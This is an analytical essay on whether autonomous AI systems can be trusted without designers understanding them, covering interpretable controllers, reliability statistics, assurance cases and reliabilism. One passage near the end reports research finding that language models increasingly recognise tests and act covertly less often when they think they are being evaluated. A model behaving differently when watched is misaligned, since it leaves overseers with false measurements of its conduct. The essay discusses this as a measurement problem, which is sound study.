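# Whether reliable autonomous AI requires transparency to its designers

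## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions with little or no human direction, such as a driverless car, a drone that inspects a mine, or a software agent. Many engineers and AI researchers hold that people can rely on such a system only if its designers can see how it works. Others think evidence about its behaviour can be enough. Much of the disagreement depends on what "rely on" and "see how it works" mean.

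Balancing a pole on a cart that can move left or right is a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program improves by trial, error and reward. In *BASIL*, Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025) used an evolutionary search, which mutates and recombines candidate controllers and keeps the ones that score well. The search produced a single rule: if the pole's angle is above −0.02 radians and its angular velocity is above −0.30, push right; otherwise push left. (Negative numbers mean leaning or swinging to the left.) The rule earned the maximum score of 500, as did a neural network of more than 30,000 numbers that they trained for comparison. A reader can learn things from the rule without running a trial, but reading the network's numbers yields nothing comparable. For instance, the rule contains no term for the cart's position, so nothing in it would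 bring the cart back from the end of its track.

Tesla has made the same replacement on public roads. Version 11 of its driving software contained over 300,000 lines of C++ code, including explicit code for roundabouts. Elon Musk said during a demonstration, reported by InsideEVs, that version 12 had "basically none of that". According to Fortune (2025), the company completed the switch from hand-written commands to a neural network at the end of September 2024.

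### What a network contains, and how people check it

A neural network is a series of simple arithmetic steps, and its weights are the fixed numbers it multiplies by. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026), a student project, describes a small network for pole balancing. Its four inputs are the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. Each of 256 units multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. A second layer of 256 units does the same with the first layer's outputs, and a last unit turns the second layer's outputs into one number, the force on the cart. The network has about 67,000 weights, counting the constants.

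Activations are the numbers the units output for one particular input. They change whenever the pole moves, while the weights stay the same. An engineer has to look at the activations to learn why the cart went left at a given moment, and at the weights to learn what the network would do in general.

Training is the procedure that sets the weights. In this project, the network earned one point for every time step in which the pole stayed within about 0.21 radians of upright, and the training algorithm repeatedly adjusted the weights to raise the expected total. The designers chose the scoring rule, the network's layout and the algorithm, but not the individual weights, and when training ends they have no list of what each weight does.

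Engineers can check a system in several ways. Testing means running the system on chosen cases and recording what it does. Interpretability research tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal workings. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system satisfies a specification, which is an exact statement of what the system must and must not do.

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference between testing a system, proving something about it, and interpreting it. The researchers trained a network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched for a short, readable program that would imitate it. On one of the training tracks, the network lapped in 54 seconds and the program in 62. On four tracks new to both, the network crashed every time and the program finished every time. These test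 results hold only for the tracks tested. The researchers also proved that as long as the last six engine-speed readings barely change, the program's acceleration command cannot jump by more than 0.49 from one step to the next. The proof covers untested tracks too, but it doesn't guarantee that the car will stay on the road. They knew of no verification tool at the time that could handle the network, with its three layers of 600 units, in a reasonable time. An interpretability researcher would have studied the network itself, for example to find out which of its 29 sensors the steering depends on. For the program's acceleration rule, anyone can see by reading it that it uses two sensors.

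### Where the claim comes from

*Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 post by Luke Muehlhauser for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, is a good guide to the claim's history. He goes back to Margaret Boden, who in 1977 compared AI researchers to the sorcerer's apprentice, who learnt enough magic to set the brooms to work but not enough to stop them flooding the castle. Boden wanted programs that let humans keep control, so she wanted them to be "intelligible and explicit", with nothing important hidden in the code. At the time, this was mostly advice to people who wrote programs by hand.

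By the 1990s the concern had shifted to systems that nobody writes by hand. Whitby (1996) observed that designers can test a neural network on a number of cases but typically never know exactly how it works. Rodvold (1999) attributed the problem to the weights, which developers can inspect without learning why the network produces a given result. Fox (1993) made a comparison with older branches of engineering, where strong design theories let designers predict how a product will fail before they build it. Nusser (2009) explained that specialists in safety-related applications distrust neural networks, even those that are very accurate on the available data, because nobody can feasibly prove that they will perform well on every possible combination of inputs.

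Muehlhauser summarized all this as what he called a common view rather than a consensus. It runs roughly as follows. Testing a black box (a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose workings they do not understand) gives some confidence that it will behave as intended. If people can inspect the system, they can also check it in other ways. But many of AI's most useful methods are among the hardest to inspect. Logic-based systems, in which people write out the system's knowledge as statements with exact meanings, are typically easier to inspect than statistical ones but are used less.

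The common view is that inspection adds ways of checking a system. This is more modest than the claim that reliable AI requires transparency, because it leaves open whether testing alone is sometimes enough.

### Three versions of the claim

Boden and Nusser also had different things in mind. Boden wanted people to stay in control of their programs, and Nusser's specialists wanted a proof. Neither argued that a system nobody understands must therefore work badly. The sentence "people can rely on a system only if its designers can see how it works" is loose enough to cover at least these claims:

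- The reliability version: a system cannot behave dependably unless its designers can see how it works.
- The confidence version: nobody can have good grounds for believing that a system is reliable unless its designers can see how it works.
- The repair version: designers cannot build such a system, or mend it when it fails, unless they can see how it works.

Reliability here means how dependably a system behaves as intended over the whole range of conditions in which people use it. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop of some thirty specialists, points out that many deployed systems are reliable only within a carefully defined set of conditions. Justified confidence is belief in a system's reliability that is supported by evidence and argument.

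The reliability version can be false while the confidence version is true. Suppose an engineer trains two pole-balancing networks, A and B, and each keeps the pole up in all 50 trial runs. Network A would also keep it up from every state it will meet in use. Network B pushes the wrong way at one combination of speed and angle that did not occur in the trials but will occur in use. The engineer cannot make sense of either network's weights. Network A is still reliable, because its behaviour does not depend on whether anyone understands it, and one such network is enough to refute the reliability version. But the engineer has the same evidence for A as for B, which is unreliable, and so has no good grounds for trusting A. If the engineer could tell the networks apart only by understanding them, the confidence version holds for this pair.

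Most of the dispute is about that "if". More trials might reveal B's flaw, and so might a computer-checked proof that no person follows. Someone who defends the confidence version has to argue that these substitutes for transparency are insufficient for the systems people care about.

The repair version's claim about building is false, at least for toy problems. Shahnazari and colleagues trained their network to a perfect score in 63 seconds, and they describe the result as fully opaque. The claim about mending is harder to dismiss. If the one-rule controller lets the cart drift, a programmer can add a condition on the cart's position and work out the effect on paper. If the network lets the cart drift, there is no obvious weight to correct. The designers can train it further, but then they have to retest it fully, since the new weights may have broken something that used to work. Rhys Ward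 gives this kind of reason in *Interpretability requirements*, guidance for the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at York, writing that developers need to understand a model to predict when it will misbehave and to correct it. This makes understanding very useful for repair, but it doesn't show that repair is impossible without it.

### Four things that people call transparency

"See how it works" is as vague as "rely on". In the plainest sense, transparency means that the designers have the code and the weights and can look up any number in them. Such access does not guarantee much understanding. Muehlhauser gives the example of a complete software copy of a human brain. Its owners could inspect every bit of it, but it would still be mostly a black box to them because neuroscience does not yet explain how brains work.

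A more demanding sense is understanding the mechanism, or knowing how the parts produce the behaviour well enough to predict what the system will do in an untried case. The one-rule controller allows this kind of understanding. In the claim, transparency to designers means the degree to which the people who build a system can find out how and why it produces its behaviour, so it requires understanding the mechanism as well as having access.

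People also use the word for a record of why the system took a particular action. Al-Tamari and Kadour trained a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions at most seven deep, to imitate their network. The tree kept the pole up in all 50 of its test runs, and their software highlights the questions and answers that lead to each push as it happens. Accident investigators want this kind of record, and Farrell and colleagues connect it with questions of liability. But a record of one push does not show what the controller would do in some other state. This record also explains the tree rather than the network, and the tree visibly works differently, jerking the cart back and forth where the network applies a smooth force.

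Lastly, a display is a screen that a person can follow while the system runs. Al-Tamari and Kadour also built one, which shows the simulated pole on one side and the active rules and a stability monitor on the other. A good display improves transparency to users, which is the degree to which operators and affected people can tell what a system is doing and why. Some standards use "transparency" mainly in this sense. But an operator can have an excellent display of a system whose designers do not understand its mechanism.

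Farrell and colleagues write that universally accepted definitions of transparency, explainability, interpretability and understandability "are yet to be found". In *In Terms of Explainability*, Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) compare four published definitions of an explanation. One requires that an explanation make any representative member of its audience understand the matter, while another requires only that it contribute to someone's understanding. A dashboard that confuses half of its operators would fail the first definition but could meet the second. In *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026) reviewed research on systems that explain themselves and found that most of the proposals remain conceptual, with no standard, formal or informal, for evaluating them.

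### Muehlhauser's open questions

Muehlhauser attached three questions to the common view, and each of them still makes trouble for it.

He asked how transparency changes with scale. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by probabilities. A logical system with 200 rules may be easier to inspect than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but it is far from clear that this still holds at 100,000 of each. At that size, he suggested, people can at least query the Bayesian network about what it "believes" on a topic X. A reader of his companion post on the forum LessWrong, *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, objected that this assumes the network has a node for exactly what people mean by X, and that they know which node it is.

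*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) illustrates the problem at a much smaller scale by comparing two rule-based players of the video game Seaquest. The older player, NUDGE, has 16 rules containing 46 conditions, and an average decision takes about 24 checks. The newer one, NEXUS, has two to four rules and takes about three checks, well within the seven or so items that people can hold in mind. But its rules only select among skills, which are carried out by neural networks that the count leaves out. NEXUS has fewer rules because these opaque networks do some of the work that rules do in NUDGE. The fully readable player needed 46 conditions even for a video game. Tesla's 300,000 lines of C++ were readable one at a time, but that is far from one person understanding them all together.

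Muehlhauser also doubted whether families of methods differ reliably in transparency, because a logic-based system and a Bayesian network can express the same model of the world. The usual ranking has some support, since *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) cites human studies in which people found decision trees easier to interpret than neural networks. Yet the same paper measures a tree's interpretability by its number of leaves, and prunes its trees for that reason, so belonging to the right family is evidently not enough. Mitchell (1998), whom Muehlhauser quotes, warned that evolved programs are often very long and full of irrelevant parts, which sometimes makes it almost impossible to work out what they do. The one-rule pole balancer is also an evolved program, but it is short because Shahnazari and colleagues subtracted points for every extra condition.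 An engineer can learn more about a system's transparency from its size, and from whether its parts stand for anything a person recognises, than from the family of methods that produced it.

His remaining question was how much of a system's transparency lies in the system and how much in the user interface through which people inspect it. Interfaces can certainly fail by themselves. Muehlhauser cites Neumann's account of Iran Air Flight 655, which US forces shot down partly because the missile system aboard the USS Vincennes had an unclear display. Readable code has an interface of a kind as well, in its comments and variable names, and another of the LessWrong readers argued that these do harm: a reviewer sees a name, assumes that the code does what the name suggests, and skips the test that would have exposed the fault. (This reader preferred black-box testing by two independent teams.)

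The line between system and interface is even harder to draw for neural networks. Muehlhauser mentions a technique that finds the inputs that most strongly activate a given unit, which gives researchers some idea of what the unit responds to. The technique makes the network a little less opaque to anyone who has the tool, without changing the weights. A network's transparency to its designers therefore depends partly on the tools they have.

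## Can testing alone show that a system is reliable?

The engineer with the two pole-balancing networks ran each one 50 times without a failure and could not tell the sound one from the flawed one. More runs would help, but the number needed depends on how low the failure rate must be. For systems that can kill people, it is often far more than anyone could carry out.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses passenger aircraft as an example. Certification rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to be so unlikely that none is expected in the working life of all the aircraft of a type. A modern type makes between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each, so the failure rate must be at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out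 that even a critical system that just meets this requirement has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

Running for an ordinary test period without failing is weak evidence that a system fails only once in a billion hours. A flight computer that failed once in 10,000 hours on average, 100,000 times too often, would still have about a 90% chance of completing a 1,000-hour test without a failure.

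### What a clean record is worth

Littlewood and Strigini derived a rule for this. Suppose the system fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour, so that it survives n hours with probability e^(−λn). Before the test, an observer has some belief about λ, which statisticians call a prior. An observer who knows nothing about the system might adopt a flat prior, on which every value of λ is equally plausible. After n hours without a failure, Bayes' theorem (the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence) reduces the plausibility of each value in proportion to e^(−λn). High rates lose most. Scaling the result so that the total probability is 1 gives the density n·e^(−λn). The chance of surviving m more hours is the average of e^(−λm) over this revised belief:

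∫ e^(−λm) · n·e^(−λn) dλ = n / (n + m), where λ runs from zero to infinity.

After n hours without failure, the chance of another n failure-free hours is 1/2, and the chance of another 10n is 1/11. If we count runs instead of hours, the engineer's 50 clean runs give an even chance of 50 more and about a 9% chance of 500 more.

An engineer with no other information needs a billion failure-free hours of testing, or around 115,000 years, for even a 50–50 chance that the system will run a billion more without failing. Bloomfield and Rushby add that testing 1,000 copies side by side would still take more than a century.

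Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli at NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, using classical statistics, which uses no prior. Their requirement was ten times stricter, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. With ten copies on test, about as many as budgets allow, the average wait for a single failure would be 114,155 years, and even with 10,000 copies it would be 114 years.

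The flat prior can be criticized for treating enormous failure rates as just as plausible as tiny ones, and Littlewood and Strigini themselves call it rather unrealistic. They therefore also asked what an observer would have to believe beforehand for a feasible test to be enough. In their example, the system must have an even chance of surviving a million hours, and the test lasts a thousand. One prior that just meets this requirement after the test already gives a 46% chance of surviving a million hours before it, and the test raises this to 50%. Another prior they try already gives 49.9%, so the test adds almost nothing. People can disagree about how best to represent ignorance, but that doesn't close the gap of several orders of magnitude between the length of the test and the period the requirement covers.

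Finding and fixing faults during testing does not close the gap either. Butler and Finelli reanalysed an experiment in which a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Assuming, generously, that this trend would continue, they calculated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so testing is slow to find those that remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they see another long run without failures as the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't.

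### What prior understanding adds

Aircraft software does get certified, and it has a good safety record. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute this to the work engineers do before testing. The engineers list the hazards and write down what the system must do to avoid them. Then they check that the detailed specification meets these requirements, that the program meets the specification, and that anything else in the program, such as an unused part of a software library, does no harm. An assurance case sets out the evidence and reasoning behind each of these claims. All this requires what Bloomfield and Rushby call near-complete understanding of how the system works, and it gives the engineers grounds for thinking that the system may contain no dangerous faults.

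That belief changes the value of a clean test. Let θ be the probability, before testing, that the system has no dangerous fault, and let x be the chance that a faulty system would survive n hours of testing. A fault-free system is certain to survive both the test and anything after it. A faulty one survives the test and then ten more stretches of the same length with probability x¹¹. By Bayes' theorem, a system that has passed the test has the following chance of surviving 10n more hours:

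(θ + (1 − θ)x¹¹) / (θ + (1 − θ)x)

Nobody knows x, so the cautious choice is the value that gives the lowest answer. Conservative Bayesian inference is based on this idea. As *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes it, the assessor considers every prior that fits the available evidence, updates each on the test results, and reports the worst outcome. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, proved that when the assessor knows only θ, the worst prior has only the two possibilities used here, that the system has no fault or that it fails at one particular rate.

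The worst value of x lies between the extremes. If x is close to 0, a faulty system would almost certainly have failed the test, so passing practically rules out a fault. If x is close to 1, the fault causes failures so rarely that it probably won't cause one in use either. For θ = 0.95, the worst value is about 0.78. A faulty system would then pass the test nearly four times in five, but would have only about a 9% chance of surviving the next ten stretches.

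The same calculation works for other lengths of time:

| Belief before the test | Chance of surviving n more hours | 10n more hours | 100n more hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior on the failure rate | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| θ = 0.5, worst case | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| θ = 0.95, worst case | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Bloomfield and Rushby summarise this as a tenfold gain, since an engineer who is 95% confident in the assurance work and then sees n hours without failure can expect another 10n. But most of the 0.96 comes from θ. A system without faults never fails, so even before testing, the engineer could claim a 95% chance that the system would survive for any length of time. In the worst case, the test adds about one percentage point.

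Testing still matters for the remaining 5%. Strigini and Povyakalo describe an aircraft system that has a 90% chance of being fault-free but would fail on 1% of flights if it did have a fault. It might meet the rule as worded, since it more likely than not would never fail, but hardly anyone would accept it. A few hundred flights without a failure would make such a fault very unlikely.

The method's weak point is its estimate of θ. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest basing it on the record of earlier products from the same process or on evidence about how many faults the checks usually catch. Records of earlier products are short. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if n earlier products all succeeded, and the observer knew nothing else, the chance that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% for ten products. Even this figure depends on the new product resembling the old ones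 and on the old ones having been free of faults, though anyone can know only that none has been found yet.

Experts also have difficulty judging the reliability of critical software. Strigini and Povyakalo note that weather forecasters and bookmakers judge probabilities well because they soon learn whether they were right, whereas a specialist in critical software sees few products and rarely learns their true failure rates. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt on Arguments for High Dependability*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of assessments made before operation that proved badly wrong. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby (2014) proposed experiments to test the theory that following a standard gives confidence that software is free of faults, and that this confidence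 supports a prediction that it will operate without failure. A figure like 95% is therefore a judgement even for conventional software.

### Why learned components may not qualify

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that engineers can justify such a figure for a neural network. Each check in the assurance process needs a reason why the system will behave properly in all circumstances. An engineer can trace a requirement to the code that fulfils it in a hand-written program, but a network gets its behaviour from training, and engineers hope that if it works on the training examples it will also work on similar ones. Driverless cars often lack even an exact requirement, since nobody has written down how accurate the car's picture of a street must be. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) similarly argue in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that machine learning undermines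 the mature methods for verifying conventional software.

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) takes a more hopeful view. It proposes applying conservative Bayesian inference to neural networks, using a weaker prior, such as some level of confidence that the network fails on no more than one in 10,000 demands (occasions when the system has to act). Generalisation bounds, which are mathematical limits on how much worse a network will do on new data than on its training data, could support this prior.

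A prior based on a generalisation bound gives the assessor a starting point, but it supports confidence only about the near future, whereas a belief that the system has no faults would also support long-term confidence. A system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each demand has only about a 37% chance of handling 10,000 demands without failure, and almost no chance of handling 100,000. The usual generalisation bounds also assume that the new data come from the same source as the old.

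The argument shows that for the most demanding uses, engineers need strong evidence from somewhere other than tests. A designer's grasp of the mechanism can justify a high value for the probability θ, but so can a computer-checked proof or a long record of very similar products. The argument therefore supports the confidence version of the claim, on which justified trust requires transparency, only where transparency is the sole source of such evidence.

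### When the test differs from the use

All these calculations assume that the conditions of testing match the conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that, strictly speaking, a program's reliability is defined only for a particular environment. The same operating system can fail far more often at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Machine learning specialists use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use.

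The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) illustrates the danger with a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, who used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. Human designers build oscillators with capacitors, components that store charge. One solution used no capacitors. Instead, it used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio aerial to pick up an oscillating signal from a nearby computer, then amplified it.

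More hours of testing on the same bench would not have revealed the problem as long as the computer stayed on. A test in another room would have, but only if someone had thought to move the board. A simulation would not have helped, because its designers would have included the features they thought relevant, and they would hardly have thought of radio reception. But an engineer who traced the circuit would have seen that it had no working capacitor and wondered where the signal came from. MIRI concludes that testing is "essential, but not sufficient", and that designers also need to understand the search process and why its results should be satisfactory.

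The formula shows that a shift in conditions between testing and use can remove all the assurance that testing provides. If a fault never appears under test conditions but is certain to appear in use, a clean test can't distinguish faulty systems from sound ones, and the chance of survival falls back to θ however long the test runs.

Nobody can list in advance all the conditions a driverless car will meet on public roads. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an accident in San Francisco in which a human driver struck a pedestrian, who landed under a driverless car belonging to the company Cruise and was dragged some distance. They ask whether any training set would have included such a case. Engineers seem to keep finding new rare and difficult situations no matter how many they collect, so a test fleet can drive for years and still meet one it has never encountered.

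*CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating the probability of failure separately for each kind of driving situation. If a car moves to a rainier city, engineers could then give more weight to the results for rain instead of relying on an average from somewhere drier. This helps when familiar situations become more or less common, but not when a car encounters a situation that nobody has listed.

Unlike aircraft software, a language model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over one training run. They looked for it in the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. They also found that models acted covertly less often when they took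 a situation for a test, which is evidence that awareness affects behaviour.

A rate of 20.6% would not be enough to ruin a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in one real case in 1,000, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a fifth of its tests. Testers would measure 0.8 cases in 1,000, a small error compared with others in this field. But if the model recognised 99% of its tests, they would measure a hundredth of the true rate, and running more tests of the same kind would only make them more certain of the wrong number. The trend is therefore more worrying than the rate itself. Counting mentions in the chain of thought may also miss cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't write that it has. Testers can try to make their cases indistinguishable from real use, or look for signs of recognition inside the model, though looking inside the model goes beyond testing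 its behaviour.

### Systems that need less evidence

The figure of 115,000 years depends on the requirement of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, and many systems have much looser requirements. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients because human surgeons fail fairly often. They also cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which designers may never assume that safety-critical software fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. The rest of the plant's safety has to come from separate systems. Showing a rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, because a worse system would have less than a 5% chance of handling them all correctly. Engineers can run that many if they can simulate the demands realistically.

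Testing can even more easily show that a system is reliable if the system rarely has to act. Strigini and Povyakalo consider a protection system that will face 100 demands in its lifetime and has passed 1,000 in testing. With a 90% prior probability of being fault-free, it has at least a 95% chance of a lifetime without failure. By the n/(n + m) rule, an engineer who knew nothing about its workings could claim 1,000/1,100, or 91%. Most of the confidence therefore comes from testing, though understanding the system adds a useful amount.

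Butler and Finelli calculated that a system needs less testing time if it receives inputs less often. Assuming that each test takes a tenth of a second, a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing to meet their reliability requirement. A system with one input a day would need 1.32 years, and one with an input a month would need 16 days. They warned against relying much on these shorter times, because systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one, and someone has to check that every answer is right.

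Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where they can, he thinks engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), lower-risk sectors commonly accept a demonstration as sufficient grounds for confidence, while safety-critical sectors usually want proof of compliance before deployment. A classroom pole balancer clearly belongs in the lower-risk group.

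Driverless cars fall in between. American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a type of driverless car is no worse than this, testers would need 275 million miles without a death, according to a calculation by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND, quoted in Strigini (2021). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years, though a large company could finish sooner with a bigger fleet. The distance falls to 69 million miles for an assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target, according to Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022).

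But matching the average driver may not satisfy the public. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, who said that even a tenfold improvement would be nowhere near enough, because 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster. They report that a target of 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers is widely accepted. At 100 times better, the required test distance grows from 275 million miles to 27.5 billion, so testing alone again cannot show that the cars meet the target before they go on sale.

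### Staged deployment and extrapolation

A new system enters service with only a few copies, so it does not need a billion hours of assurance at the start. Its operators might be content to know that no copy will fail dangerously in the first year, which Bloomfield and Rushby put at perhaps 10⁵ hours of operation. With good prior assurance and the tenfold gain, 10⁴ hours of testing would be enough, which ten copies can complete in about six weeks. A first year without dangerous failures then supports a larger fleet in the second year, and so on.

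How much this achieves again depends on the prior. Suppose an operator with a flat prior has 10⁴ clean hours and pauses to reassess each time the total doubles. Each doubling has an even chance of passing without a failure, and it takes about 17 of them to reach 10⁹ hours. The chance of getting there without a failure is 10⁴/10⁹, or one in 100,000, which is the same as the n/(n + m) rule gives for running to 10⁹ hours without pausing. But with θ = 0.95, the chance of never having a failure is at least 95%, however many stages there are.

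With staged deployment, the operator is likely to discover a bad system while the fleet is small and can still be withdrawn. Staging does not make the system itself any safer, and some of the evidence comes from exposing people to a system that nobody has yet shown to be safe.

The 2022 paper by Bishop and colleagues turns this into a method for deciding how fast a fleet may grow. They calculate a "confidence horizon", the amount of future operation for which the risk of an accident stays below an agreed limit. Each mile without an accident extends the horizon, but a fleet twice as large uses it up in half the time. They expect the method to be easiest to apply to small numbers of vehicles with limited tasks in protected places, such as trucks in an open-cast mine. It is hardest to apply to cars sold to millions of people for use on any road.

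Software updates make reliability harder to show by testing, because a retrained network is strictly speaking a new system with no record of its own. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent work that lets an assessor carry over some of the old version's record, given certain assumptions that the change was an improvement. But someone has to justify those assumptions, and for a network that nobody understands, this raises the original problem of whether testing alone is enough.

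Another approach is to measure how close a system comes to failing, as well as whether it fails. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so for any request there is some probability that it will give a harmful answer, and researchers can estimate this probability even if no harmful answer appears in the sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) found that the highest such probability in a set of requests rises predictably as the set grows. By extending the trend, they could forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

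This improves on counting failures. Littlewood and Strigini saw no software equivalent of the stress that a mechanical engineer increases until a part breaks, but these probabilities provide something similar for language models. They can also be used without understanding how the model works. However, a factor of 1,000 is well short of the factor of 100,000 between 10⁴ and 10⁹ hours, and the forecast depends on the trend continuing and on real users sending the same kinds of requests as the testers did.

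## Can a system be reliable although nobody understands it?

A system can be reliable although nobody understands it, as the sound pole-balancing network was when nobody could make sense of its weights. People disagree about whether anyone can have good grounds for relying on such a system. Testing can supply those grounds when the reliability requirement is loose. People who think greater trust in opaque systems can be justified usually point to things we already rely on without understanding them, such as computer simulations, medicines and other people.

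### Trusting a process without checking its steps

A computer simulation of an epidemic runs through far more steps than anyone could check. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, call a process opaque to a person who cannot access and check all the steps that justify its result. Most processes in computational science are opaque in this sense to everyone. If checking each step were the only way to justify a belief, nobody could justifiably believe their results.

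Durán and Formanek's solution is a version of the philosopher Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next cup is more likely to be good too, whereas a good cup from a bad machine is luck. The person drinking the coffee doesn't need to know how the machine works.

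For computers, the argument has three premises:

- A belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.
- Whether a process is reliable depends on how often its results are true, and not on whether anyone can follow its steps.
- People can find out that a process is reliable without following its steps.

The first two premises don't help the engineer who has two pole-balancing networks. They imply that she is justified in believing the sound network's output but not the flawed one's, even though her evidence about the two is identical. Durán and Formanek recognize that ordinary reliabilism does not require anyone to know that a process is reliable, so it cannot explain why scientists work so hard to check. They therefore add that a researcher who relies on a method of checking must be able to give reasons for thinking that the method works. They admit that they cannot say where this chain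 of reasons ends.

So the argument depends mostly on the third premise. Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence for it. The first is verification and validation, which means checking that the program correctly solves the scientists' equations and that its results match measurements. The second is robustness analysis, which means building several different models and seeing whether they agree. Ajelli and colleagues did this with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and their contacts and the other representing whole populations linked by travel. The third is the past successes and failures of similar methods. The fourth is expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak on its own.

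Only part of this applies to neural networks. Engineers can verify a simulation program against the written equations behind it. A network trained on examples usually has no such equations, so engineers can compare its answers with measurements but lack the evidence that comes from understanding what the program is supposed to compute.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and treats technical performance as only part of the evidence for reliability. The rest is how well an algorithm fits established scientific knowledge and whether researchers accept it after debate and replication. Durán understands reliability as a tendency to be right over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet.

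Durán's example of a good score that justifies nothing is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of them of people without convictions, and reported a score that Durán describes as about 95% accuracy. To rule out mere memorisation of the photographs, they retrained the network with the labels shuffled at random, and accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. Durán still denies that the network's output could justify calling anyone a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network contained nothing about either.

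Durán thinks transparency would not have helped Wu and Zhang, because identifying the features that produced an answer doesn't justify believing it. That conclusion seems hasty. If the network had been responding to differences in how the two sets of photographs were taken, for example, anyone who discovered this would have had a strong reason to distrust the network. Durán concedes in a footnote that a supporter of transparency could make a similar argument.

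He also accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations came close to what local doctors thought best. He leaves open how to weigh the different kinds of evidence. Reliabilism makes a good case that confidence in a system can be justified without inspecting its mechanism, but it doesn't give an aircraft certifier a way to show that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours.

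### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and are still not certain why it works. In both cases they had good grounds for prescribing the drug, because they could see that patients got better.

Explanations, however, have sometimes misled doctors badly. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. In one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancers and died more often than those who did not, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

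Defenders of opaque machines argue that doctors are justified in using a treatment, such as lithium, that careful trials have shown to work, whether or not anyone knows the mechanism. They add that trials are a better guide than explanations where knowledge of causes is patchy. By the same reasoning, people may rely on an opaque system for the uses in which it has passed equally careful trials. On this view, insisting on a readable system that makes more mistakes would harm patients for no good reason.

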